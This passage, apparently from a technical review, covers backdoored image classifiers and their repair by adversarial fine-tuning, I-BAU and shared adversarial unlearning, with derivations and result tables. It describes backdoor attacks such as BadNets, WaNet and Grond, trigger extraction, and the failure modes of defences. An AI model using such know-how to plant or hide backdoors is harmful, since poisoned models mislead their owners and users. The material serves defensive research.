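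The same test helps interpret the modest surpluses in the target class that several attacks produced on CIFAR-10. SSBA is the most informative of these attacks because its trigger reaches the class token by about layer 6. With 5% of the data poisoned, the average similarity in layer 9 was −0.21 both for examples in the target class and for the rest, so PGD was probably making ordinary mistakes that happened to favour class 0. On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, one SSBA model classified 69.5% of its adversarial examples as the target class. Similarity in layer 6 was 0.81 for those examples and 0.25 for the rest, so that unusually high share seems to come from the backdoor.

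The results for WaNet are less clear on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. With 10% of the data poisoned, more than a third of all adversarial examples were classified as the target class, but this group's average similarity in layer 7 was only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Some of these examples evidently followed the trigger's direction closely, while others did not follow it at all. With 1% poisoned, the two groups were indistinguishable in that layer. So the backdoor may explain only part of the surplus, even for the attack that first suggested the connection.

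When PGD started from triggered images, it pushed the later layers strongly against the trigger's direction for every attack. This happened even with many images that didn't return to their true class. Having to reverse the backdoor's effect would explain why triggered images take more steps to flip than clean ones.

### Triggers cut out of adversarial examples

Another way to test the connection is to take a pattern from an adversarial example and see whether it works as a trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) did this for patch attacks, without using the original trigger or the training data, in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*.

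Adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network usually look like noise, so Sun and colleagues first converted the backdoored network into a smoothed one, whose adversarial examples tend to contain shapes and colours that people can recognise. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes the class that the classifier predicts most often. When they ran an untargeted attack on the smoothed network, dense patches of colour appeared in the images, often in the colours of the trigger. A person then picked out a suspicious region and either cropped it or made a plain 30 × 30 pixel patch in its colour.

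They pasted these patches onto other images and tested them on the original backdoored network. On a five-class ImageNet classifier with a BadNets backdoor, the best patch succeeded 89.20% of the time, compared with 72.60% for the attacker's trigger. The extracted patches also beat the attacker's trigger on the five other ImageNet networks in the main comparison. Patches cropped at random from the same adversarial images succeeded only 11.02% of the time on the five-class network, so the choice of region mattered.

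A small patch can sometimes fool a network that has no backdoor, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers. The resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate study, people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on networks whose triggers they didn't know. Their patches worked 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. Another group used adversarial examples of the original networks, without smoothing, and still succeeded 80% of the time on backdoored networks and 5% on clean ones. Each group had only five people, but the difference in success rates between backdoored and clean networks is large.

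This is strong evidence because each patch came from one image and worked on many others, as a trigger does. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is fitted to a single image. The result also avoids the problem with feature distances because it depends on the pattern's effect on new images rather than on the similarity of two sets of activations.

Very different perturbation budgets may explain why this result seems to conflict with the lack of alignment for BadNets in vision transformers. Sun and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 20 or 60. A budget of 20 is enough to change every colour value in a 30 × 30 patch by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 60 is enough to replace the patch completely. The PGD attack on the transformers could change each value by only 0.03.

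The extracted patches often looked unlike the original trigger. When the trigger was black and white, like the pandas in the training images, no obvious patch of colour appeared. Patterns cropped from more heavily perturbed images still succeeded 88.60% of the time, compared with 75.80% for the trigger. Sun and colleagues had planted the backdoor in several of these networks by training only the last layer of an existing network. The earlier neurons were unchanged, so the backdoor must have relied on features that the network already had. An attack can evidently exploit a backdoor even when poisoned training created no neurons for it.

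### Backdoors planted as bait

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) uses the connection to detect adversarial attacks. The defender plants backdoors, called trapdoors, in their own network. Later targeted attacks tend to produce adversarial examples whose internal features resemble those of the trapdoor. The defender knows the trapdoor, so they can check for this resemblance.

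Here the attacker chooses the target class in advance, so the trapdoor affects only how the attack reaches it. This supports the idea that a backdoor offers gradient attacks an easy route, though not the only one. Nicholas Carlini later published a partial break of the defence, in which adversarial examples evaded detection by its basic version.

### When another class is closer

Even if the target class is easy to reach, an untargeted attack will lead there only if no other wrong class is easier to reach. Abad and colleagues found networks in which other classes were easier. They ran untargeted PGD on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four different backdoors, and the target class was among the least common predictions. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the adversarial examples were classified as the target, well below both chance and the 40% that Mu and colleagues reported.

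The networks differed in ways that may matter. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet, and their WaNet network had a clean accuracy of 78.90% and an attack success rate of 60.29%. The WaNet network in Mu and colleagues' repair experiments scored far higher on both. A weak backdoor can't be the whole reason, because Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked 97.30% of the time and PGD still didn't favour its target class.

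Their explanation is that the backdoor is always available, but for most images an ordinary error is closer. They measured this for BadNets by computing the trigger's direction in the network's features, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, and moving the features of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger itself would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog may well make the network classify it as a cat before the features have moved that far.

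Abad and colleagues designed an attack to reach the backdoor by raising the probability of the target class and rewarding movement along the trigger's direction. With a budget of 32/255, it succeeded on 99.78% of images for BadNets and 100% for WaNet. They call the resulting perturbations alternative triggers because they look different from the original trigger but push the features the same way. Since the attack explicitly rewards this movement, its success shows that such perturbations exist but doesn't show that an ordinary attack would produce them.

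## Fine-tuning on adversarial examples with their correct labels

A defender who doesn't know the target class can't tell which adversarial examples activate the backdoor and which cause ordinary misclassifications. Adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) therefore uses them all. The defender makes an adversarial example from every image in the repair set, keeps the image's correct label, and trains the backdoored network on the results. Mu and colleagues proposed AFT for defenders with a small clean repair set, as the simple version of a method that also handles poisoned data.

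### The procedure

The defender starts with the weights θ′ of the backdoored network f and a clean set of images x with correct labels y.

1. Run an untargeted attack such as PGD against the backdoored network on each image. This gives a perturbed image x + r, which the defender stores with the original label y.
2. Starting from θ′, fine-tune the network to minimise the average loss L(f(x + r), y) over the perturbed images.
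3. Continue fine-tuning on the unaltered images x, again with the labels y.

Niu and colleagues explain that step 2 sharply reduces the attack success rate but lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and that step 3 then restores this accuracy. A defender who has clean data goes through the steps only once.

Standard adversarial training keeps recomputing the perturbations against the network's current weights. AFT computes them once, before fine-tuning, so every example is one that the original backdoored network misclassifies. Training therefore targets that network's weaknesses, including the backdoor. AFT also takes less computation. Ten-step PGD on 2,500 images requires 25,000 gradient computations, which adversarial training would repeat on every pass through the data. But the network may learn to resist these particular perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones.

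### What the correct labels teach the network

Suppose the defender has 5% of CIFAR-10, which is 2,500 images or about 250 per class. The backdoor's target class is airplane, and the target-class share is 40%. If every attack succeeds, the network classifies 1,000 of the perturbed images as airplanes. None of them shows an airplane, because an attack on an airplane image succeeds only if the network assigns it to another class. The 1,000 images therefore come from the other nine classes, perhaps 111 from each. The defender can use them as substitutes for triggered images, with their correct labels of "dog", "frog", "truck" and so on.

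If the network gives a perturbed image of a dog a 95% probability of being an airplane and a 3% probability of being a dog, the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.03), or about 3.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals that class's probability, so a training step lowers the airplane score using a gradient of 0.95. For an unaltered image of a dog that the network already recognises, the airplane probability might be 0.001, which makes the gradient 950 times smaller. This is one reason why fine-tuning on clean images alone can leave a backdoor in place.

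Fine-tuning could correct the network's prediction for a single perturbed dog in many ways, some of which wouldn't affect the backdoor. Fewer of them would work for 1,000 examples. If the perturbations activate the backdoor, the examples share an internal signal that poisoning taught the network to read as "airplane", whatever else the image contains. That signal now occurs with nine different labels and doesn't help to predict any of them. To lower the loss, the network has to give the signal less weight and rely on what is visible of the dog or the truck.

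The labels need to come from many classes. If all 1,000 examples were dogs, the network could lower its loss by learning that the signal means "dog". It would then classify triggered ships and frogs as dogs, and the attack success rate would be near zero even though the trigger still changed the network's predictions.

Of the remaining 1,500 examples, about 250 are airplanes that the attack moved to another class. Training on their correct labels discourages the network from solving the problem by rarely predicting "airplane". The other 1,250 are ordinary confusions, such as dogs misclassified as cats. Correcting them should make the network more robust, but it has no obvious effect on the backdoor.

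Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived conditions for an example to be useful in unlearning. They approximate the network as linear in its weights, so that training on an example x moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x). Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ_c the weights after learning the clean task, and θ_b the weights after also learning the backdoor. The examples should then satisfy

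∇f(x) ∥ θ_b − θ_c and ∇f(x) ⊥ θ_c − θ₀.

The first condition means that training on x can reverse the change that the backdoor made to the weights. The second means that this training doesn't disturb what the network learned about clean images. For adversarial examples, Zhu and colleagues turn these conditions into requirements on predictions. The backdoored network should assign the example to the target class, while a clean network should still classify it correctly.

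By this standard, at most 1,000 of the 2,500 examples are useful, and probably fewer, since some perturbations that produce "airplane" might fool a clean network too. The defender has no clean network to check this with, so Zhu and colleagues' method uses the network under repair instead and searches for examples that meet both requirements. Their derivation is only a guide to real networks, which aren't linear in their weights. They also note that for some attacks the clean task and the backdoor overlap, so no example can fully meet both requirements.

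### Results with a clean repair set

Mu and colleagues compared AFT with other repair methods, giving each the same 5% clean repair set. The table shows results for AFT, Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which perturbs the network's weights to find backdoor neurons and then removes them. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in per cent. Before repair, the ASR was at least 95.8% in every case.

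| Dataset and attack | Neural Cleanse | ANP | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.73 / 0.83 | 93.39 / 1.66 | 94.20 / 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 93.28 / 0.63 | 92.03 / 1.81 | 93.98 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 92.23 / 1.79 | 92.48 / 1.27 | 93.35 / 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 94.65 / 99.24 | 93.42 / 1.36 | 93.01 / 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.15 / 99.50 | 93.36 / 0.62 | 94.32 / 0.46 |
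| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.78 / 0.12 | 95.13 / 1.35 | 94.43 / 0.47 |
| GTSRB, Blend | 96.48 / 5.81 | 94.02 / 2.68 | 94.57 / 1.72 |
| GTSRB, SIG | 93.40 / 1.32 | 93.32 / 3.65 | 94.05 / 1.78 |
| GTSRB, input-aware | 99.27 / 99.84 | 95.88 / 1.68 | 96.68 / 0.99 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 98.97 / 98.78 | 96.47 / 0.94 | 96.56 / 0.47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 62.86 / 1.84 | 63.05 / 3.93 | 63.23 / 1.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blend | 62.20 / 3.96 | 62.49 / 0.61 | 62.37 / 1.19 |
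| Tiny-ImageNet, SIG | 61.34 / 4.13 | 63.85 / 4.56 | 62.58 / 4.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 58.34 / 34.21 | 54.82 / 16.98 | 60.52 / 5.32 |

On CIFAR-10, AFT reduced the ASR from 98.96–100% to 0.46–1.39%, about what a clean network would show. Accuracy fell by at most 1.64 percentage points, for the input-aware attack, and rose slightly for the WaNet network.

The repair reduced accuracy more on GTSRB, by between 2.4 and 4.8 points. The BadNets network misclassified about 1% of ordinary traffic signs before the repair and 5.6% after it. An owner might not accept that error rate in a sign detector, even with the ASR down to 0.47%.

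On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy again fell only slightly, and the remaining ASR was 1.19% to 5.32%. If a clean network with 62% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the 199 wrong classes, it would put only about 0.2% of images in the target class, so the remaining ASR was roughly six to 27 times this baseline. The same calculation for GTSRB gives about four to 13 times. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the triggers' effect on these datasets, but probably not all of it.

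AFT also worked on all-to-all attacks, which Neural Cleanse could not repair. On CIFAR-10, AFT reduced the attack success rate from 84–94% to 0.62–1.01%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.24 points. Training with the correct labels reverses each class's errors separately, so the defender doesn't have to identify any target class.

Niu and colleagues also ran a test on larger images from ten ImageNet classes. After AFT, ASR was between 0.48% and 1.69%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Neural Cleanse did about as well on ASR for the three fixed triggers, but accuracy fell by 12 to 17 points.

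Neural Cleanse is competitive with AFT when the trigger is fixed. It left a lower ASR than AFT for BadNets and Blend on CIFAR-10 and for BadNets and SIG on GTSRB, while AFT did better in the other five fixed-trigger tests in the table. AFT's main advantage is against the input-aware attack and WaNet, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't rule out either one.

ANP came much closer to AFT, with an average ASR of 1.34% on CIFAR-10 compared with AFT's 1.00%. That is a difference of about 30 images among the 9,000 triggered test images, which chance could easily produce. When Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran each defence ten times against the same attack in *SoK*, a survey and re-test of backdoor defences, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. The gap is more convincing for WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where ANP left an ASR of 16.98% and reduced accuracy by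 six points.

These comparisons don't establish why AFT works. Fine-tuning on clean images alone cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 4% and 13%, so part of the effect may come from further training. One test would be to run AFT twice, once with only the adversarial examples classified as the target class and once with an equal number classified as other classes. If both worked equally well, the resemblance to triggered images would matter less than Mu and colleagues suppose.

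### Choosing the perturbation without knowing the attack

Mu and colleagues chose perturbation settings separately for each attack, which also affects these repair results. A real defender wouldn't know whether the trigger is a patch or a warp, so they would have to use the same budget and number of steps for both.

The defender couldn't find the best settings by trial and error either. After trying a small and a large budget, they could compare the two repaired networks' accuracy on clean images, but they would need the trigger to compare ASR. They could instead use the largest budget that still leaves acceptable accuracy after the second fine-tuning. The published results show what AFT can achieve with suitable settings, but not how it performs under this rule, and a single fixed setting could give worse results.

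In their survey of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that researchers had mostly chosen their methods' settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for an unfamiliar situation. They then re-tested 15 defences with the default settings in the published code. AFT was not among them, but two related methods were. I-BAU fine-tunes a network against universal perturbations. AIBD, which Yin and colleagues built on their finding about triggered images, trains on poisoned data and gives suspected triggered images new labels derived from adversarial attacks.

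AIBD and I-BAU both did badly on CIFAR-100. After AIBD, the networks' clean accuracy averaged about 3%, so they were useless whatever their ASR. I-BAU left an accuracy of about 39% and an ASR of about 25%. Both defences did similar damage to networks trained on entirely clean data, where accuracy was 3.6% after AIBD and 39.6% after I-BAU. On the full ImageNet dataset, I-BAU reduced accuracy to almost zero.

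Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably understate what several of the defences can do. Niu and colleagues, for instance, measured at least 97% accuracy for I-BAU on GTSRB. But for a defender facing an unknown attack, the default settings give a more realistic ASR than tuned ones. Accuracy is easier to protect, because a defender with clean images can measure it and try again if it collapses.

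### Adversarial training on poisoned data

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary adversarial training prevents backdoors, though one might expect it to if training on adversarial examples removes them. Niu and colleagues themselves write that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors when the training data is poisoned.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that training on adversarial examples with their correct labels can strengthen a backdoor. They poisoned 5% of the training data by adding a small patch to images of the target class and keeping the correct labels. They then trained two copies of each network, one normally and one adversarially, starting from scratch or from a pretrained model. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, from 64.1% to 99.9%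 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Even with a one-pixel trigger, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Their explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fine patterns that a small perturbation can erase. A patch survives such perturbations because it changes the pixels it covers by much more than the perturbation budget of 8/255, and in the poisoned data it reliably predicts the target class. With fewer fragile features to use, the network is more likely to rely on the patch.

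This account fits triggers on correctly labelled images best. An ordinary network may barely respond to such a trigger, as with SIG, so adversarial training could strengthen the response. With false labels, ordinary training already produces an ASR near 100%, which adversarial training can barely raise. The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) recommended a similarly narrow claim, that robust networks use different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's class.

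Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the outcome depends on the size and type of the perturbation. They trained networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and first varied the L∞ budget. With a 3 × 3 patch trigger, the ASR rose as the budget grew and was still 100% at 12/255, as Weng and colleagues' results would suggest. At 16/255 it dropped to almost zero, but accuracy was only about 70%.

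Spatial perturbations, which move pixels instead of changing their colours, prevented the patch attack with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving the pixels distorts the patch enough to stop the network from learning it. With spatial adversarial training, the ASR was close to zero at about 85% accuracy. The same training reduced the ASR for Blend only to about 80%, whereas L∞ training with a small budget of 4/255 stopped that attack. Every kind of perturbation they tried easily prevented WaNet.

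They also tested whether the perturbations had to be adversarial. The table gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent, for random perturbations that lowered accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones did.

| Training on poisoned CIFAR-10 | BadNets (spatial perturbation) | Blend (change in pixel values) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.82 / 100.00 | 94.50 / 98.47 |
| Random perturbations | 83.68 / 44.98 | 86.92 / 56.86 |
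| Adversarial perturbations | 84.21 / 3.03 | 87.17 / 4.56 |

At similar accuracy, adversarial perturbations reduced the ASR far more than random ones. This indirectly supports AFT, because it suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters.

Gao and colleagues combined spatial perturbations with a small L∞ budget so that a defender wouldn't have to guess the trigger type. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 97.24% to 2.44%, while average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 5.46% and accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to 56.18%. One version of Blend that overlays random noise still succeeded 22.88% of the time. The combination reduced accuracy much more than Mu and colleagues reported for AFT.

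Adversarial training may also be more useful after a defender has removed some of the poison. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) filter out suspicious images and then train adversarially on the rest. They report that this removes backdoors about as well as more complex methods designed for poisoned data.

### How repairing a finished network differs

AFT with a clean repair set avoids the problem that Weng and colleagues identified. When a network trains on poisoned data, relying on the trigger lowers its loss on every pass through the data. A clean repair set contains no triggered images with the target label, so relying on the trigger does not help the network fit it, although adversarial training may still push the network towards robust features.

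Another difference is that AFT starts from a network with a complete backdoor that PGD can find, while a network trained from scratch has no backdoor at first. This difference is probably less important. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the backdoor within a few passes through the data, so PGD would also have a backdoor to exploit for most of an adversarial training run.

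Weng and colleagues' results show that repair can succeed against a backdoor that adversarial training did not prevent. Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a complex watermark trigger, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on a normally trained network with the same kind of trigger. The poisoned images had correct labels for the first network and false labels for the second, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

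Having a clean repair set does not make the perturbations match the trigger. Gao and colleagues also tried L2 budgets of up to about 2, with unsatisfactory results against patches. Turning a 3 × 3 square white takes an L2 change of about 5.2 from black and about 2.6 from mid-grey, so their perturbations could not have produced such a patch on either background. AFT faces the same limit, yet it reduced the ASR for BadNets to 1.09% on CIFAR-10. Perhaps its perturbations activated the backdoor without looking like the patch, as some of the triggers that Sun and colleagues extracted did. Mu and colleagues may instead have chosen a larger budget for BadNets, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to do that.

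A similar kind of perturbation does not guarantee success either. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Grond, an attack whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. On three CIFAR-10 architectures, adversarial training made the networks much more robust to PGD but did not lower Grond's ASR, even though it should be well suited to such a trigger. It is unknown whether AFT would do better with a clean repair set, and Grond would be a harder test for it than any of the five attacks in the original comparison.

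## Universal and shared adversarial examples

Adversarial fine-tuning uses every error that PGD finds, including those unrelated to the backdoor. Two other methods are more selective. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) looks for one perturbation that causes errors on many images, as a fixed trigger does. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for perturbations that make the original backdoored network and the network under repair give the same wrong answer, as a trigger does until the backdoor is removed.

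### One perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, state the repair as a single optimisation problem. The defender has n clean images x_i with labels y_i and chooses the weights θ that

minimise, over θ, the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of (1/n)·Σ L(f(x_i + r), y_i).

The maximisation finds the perturbation r that raises the average loss the most, and the minimisation adjusts the weights until even that perturbation does little harm. Adversarial training has the same form, except that each image gets its own r, which can exploit details of that image. A universal perturbation has to work on images of dogs, ships and frogs alike, as the trigger already does in a backdoored network.

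Like I-BAU, Neural Cleanse looks for a universal pattern, but it searches separately for each target class and unlearns the result once. I-BAU alternates between searching and unlearning, and its search looks for a pattern that causes any misclassification. It can therefore, in principle, find an all-to-all backdoor, since a patch that makes the model classify dogs as frogs and frogs as horses raises the loss on both.

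Using one perturbation for all images may also help the repair carry over to new images. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error on unseen images. With a separate perturbation for each image, one term of the bound is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values in an image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is about 55.

### Why simple alternation is unstable

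The obvious procedure is to compute a universal perturbation, take a training step against it and repeat. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate tended to fall, but slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs.

They blame this partly on the standard algorithm for universal perturbations, which computes a perturbation for each image and adds up the results. If one image needs a brighter pixel and another needs the same pixel darker, the two changes cancel.

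The other problem is the gradient used to update the weights. Write H(r, θ) for the average loss and r(θ) for the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are θ. If the weights change, the search will return a different perturbation, so the full gradient has two parts:

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dr/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂r.

Simple alternation keeps only ∂H/∂θ, which treats the perturbation r as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when r maximizes H. If that maximum lies inside the budget, ∂H/∂r is zero, so the second part of the gradient, which accounts for how r changes with θ, vanishes. But a search of a few steps stops short of the maximum, so this part is not zero.

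I-BAU estimates the missing part. At a maximum, ∂H/∂r = 0, and this must remain true as the weights change. Differentiating that condition gives

dr/dθ = −(∂²H/∂r²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂r∂θ.

The resulting gradient is the implicit hypergradient. "Implicit" means that the formula uses only the search's final perturbation, not the steps that led to it.

A one-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Let the loss be H = θr − r²/2, with θ = 2. The loss is highest at r = θ = 2, where it equals θ²/2, so the true gradient of the worst-case loss is θ = 2. Suppose the search stops halfway, at r = 1. Simple alternation then uses ∂H/∂θ = r = 1, half the correct value. The correction adds the product of ∂H/∂r and dr/dθ. Here ∂H/∂r = θ − r = 1 and the formula gives dr/dθ = 1, so the corrected gradient is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which matches the true gradient.

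The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In a real network, the formula for dr/dθ holds only where ∂H/∂r = 0, and the correction is zero there. I-BAU uses the formula as an approximation near such a point. Its convergence proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

In the same BadNets test, I-BAU removed most of the backdoor in one weight update, and the ASR fell more smoothly than under simple alternation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hypergradient, because I-BAU also replaces the old algorithm for universal perturbations with a direct search on the average loss.

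### How well I-BAU worked

Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU 5,000 clean images and tested it on networks whose training data was 20% poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.28% to 12.30% for BadNets and from 99.78% to 12.96% for Blend. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for BadNets and 2.5 points for Blend. For an all-to-all patch, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 85.02% to 10.46% and accuracy by six points, whereas Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 82.88%.

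They count an ASR near 10% as a success, because random guessing among ten classes would produce it. That standard is lenient. If their figures leave out images of the target class, a clean network with 83% accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an ASR of about 1.9%. They also reported the CIFAR-10 results at the point where I-BAU had lowered accuracy by about as much as the best competing method did, and a defender would not have that reference point.

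The results were better on GTSRB, where the remaining ASR was at most 5.11% across eight attacks and accuracy rose slightly. I-BAU took about seven seconds to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On GTSRB, I-BAU took eight seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 31 minutes because it has to search 43 classes.

I-BAU assumes that the attacker adds the same trigger to every image, an assumption that WaNet and the input-aware attack violate. Zeng and colleagues include case studies of both attacks, but their formulation gives no reason to expect I-BAU to succeed against either.

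### Adversarial examples that two networks share

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of a common trigger and again gives each image its own perturbation. It selects perturbations by comparing the original backdoored network f₀, which stays fixed, with the network under repair f, which starts as a copy of f₀.

Suppose a perturbed picture of a dog fools f. There are three possibilities:

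- **Both networks give the same wrong answer**, for example "airplane". In symbols, f(x + r) = f₀(x + r) ≠ y. This is a shared adversarial example.
- **Only the network under repair is wrong.** It answers "cat", while f₀ still answers "dog".
- **The networks give different wrong answers.** One answers "cat" and the other "airplane".

Any triggered image that still works must be a shared example. The attacker trained f₀ to predict the target class when the trigger is present, and if the backdoor has survived, f predicts the same class.

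This leads to a bound on the ASR. The backdoor risk is the share of repair-set images from outside the target class l that network f classifies as l when the trigger is added. The adversarial risk is the share of the same images for which some perturbation within the budget fools f. The bound rests on the assumption that the trigger's change to each image also stays within this budget.

1. Take an image x on which the trigger worked before the repair, so that f₀(Trigger(x)) = l. If the trigger still works, f(Trigger(x)) = l as well, and the two networks share the same wrong answer.
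2. Since the trigger is within the budget, Trigger(x) is one of the perturbed images that the search may consider. It is therefore a shared adversarial example, and the shared-example risk counts x.
3. For the few images on which the trigger originally failed, the risk counts any adversarial example of f. If the repair somehow made the trigger work on one of them, this would include it.
4. Every image that the backdoor risk counts is now in the shared-example risk too. Everything in the shared-example risk is an adversarial example of f, so the adversarial risk counts it as well.

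Therefore

backdoor risk ≤ shared-example risk ≤ adversarial risk.

Suppose that in a set of 100 images, the trigger still works on three images, ten images have a shared adversarial example, and 90 have an adversarial example of some kind. Ordinary adversarial training tries to correct all 90, but correcting the ten is enough to remove the backdoor. In one run of adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, Wei and colleagues measured a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the adversarial risk and the backdoor risk.

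The proof requires only that the trigger lie within the budget, so adversarial examples need not concentrate in the target class. Eliminating every shared example would therefore eliminate the backdoor even in networks like those Abad and colleagues found, where untargeted PGD almost never reaches the target class.

But an actual search finds only some of the shared examples. If it keeps finding pictures of dogs that both networks classify as cats, the network may learn to classify those correctly and still respond to the trigger. The bound does not depend on the target-class share, but a high share would still make the search more productive.

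The defender also can't compute the shared-example risk as defined, because they know neither the target class nor the images on which the trigger worked. SAU counts shared examples on all images instead. If the trigger originally worked on 97% of the images, this loosens the bound by at most three points. With ten equally common classes, including the target class's own images adds a factor of at most 10/9. If 2% of all images had a shared example, the ASR on the repair set would be at most 2 × 10/9 + 3, or about 5.2%. PGD can miss shared examples, so if a defender measures 2%, the true figure may be higher.

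### The losses for searching and unlearning

SAU alternates between a search for shared examples and an update of the weights. Write p and p₀ for the class probabilities that f and f₀ give to the perturbed image x + r. For each image, the search solves

maximise 0.01 · ½[CE(p, y) + CE(p₀, y)] − JS(p, p₀) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

CE is the cross-entropy loss, so the first term rewards perturbations that move both networks away from the correct class. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Subtracting it rewards perturbations on which the networks agree.

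Wei and colleagues run five steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale (51/255), more than six times the usual 8/255. A larger budget is more likely to include the trigger.

For the update, let c be the class that the backdoored network f₀ assigns to the perturbed image. The new weights

minimise CE(f(x), y) − log(1 − p_c), where the second term applies only if c ≠ y.

The first term preserves accuracy on the unaltered image. The second penalises f for assigning probability to the wrong class that the backdoored network predicts. If that class is "airplane" and f gives it a probability of 0.95, the penalty is −ln(0.05), or 3.0. At a probability of 0.05, the penalty is −ln(0.95), or 0.05.

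AFT trains the network to classify the perturbed image of a dog as a dog. SAU's penalty also disappears if the network classifies the image as a cat. SAU's looser requirement should reduce accuracy less, but it allows a triggered image to end up in another wrong class.

At the start, f and f₀ are identical, so every adversarial example is shared. As f changes, restricting the search to shared examples makes it skip weaknesses that fine-tuning introduced and focus on those left over from the backdoored network. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 method instead looks for examples that fool the backdoored network but not the one under repair.

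### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and gave each repair method a clean set of 5%. One of their attacks, the low-frequency attack, overlays a smooth pattern. Each cell gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.05 / 1.27 | 90.88 / 4.88 | 89.15 / 1.21 | 89.31 / 1.53 |
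| CIFAR-10, Blend | 93.47 / 99.92 | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.97 / 84.88 | 88.66 / 13.99 | 90.96 / 6.14 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 84.48 / 98.27 | 83.36 / 36.42 | 85.85 / 1.28 | 88.56 / 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 92.61 / 0.76 | 91.04 / 1.32 | 90.29 / 63.36 | 91.59 / 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 91.80 / 7.53 | 91.33 / 2.22 | 90.91 / 3.37 | 91.26 / 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 90.99 / 0.58 | 92.62 / 60.17 | 88.15 / 2.17 | 90.84 / 1.79 |
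| CIFAR-10, low-frequency | 93.19 / 99.28 | 91.62 / 1.41 | 92.64 / 39.99 | 89.09 / 21.83 | 90.32 / 4.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 56.23 / 100.00 | 51.52 / 0.10 | 43.45 / 0.00 | 52.67 / 98.31 | 51.52 / 0.53 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blend | 56.03 / 99.71 | 52.55 / 93.21 | 43.93 / 6.11 | 52.73 / 92.96 | 50.30 / 0.06 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, input-aware | 57.45 / 98.85 | 56.20 / 0.09 | 35.39 / 0.00 | 50.63 / 56.12 | 54.11 / 0.33 |
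| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 56.78 / 99.49 | 53.33 / 0.23 | 36.16 / 0.07 | 54.40 / 94.86 | 54.65 / 85.75 |
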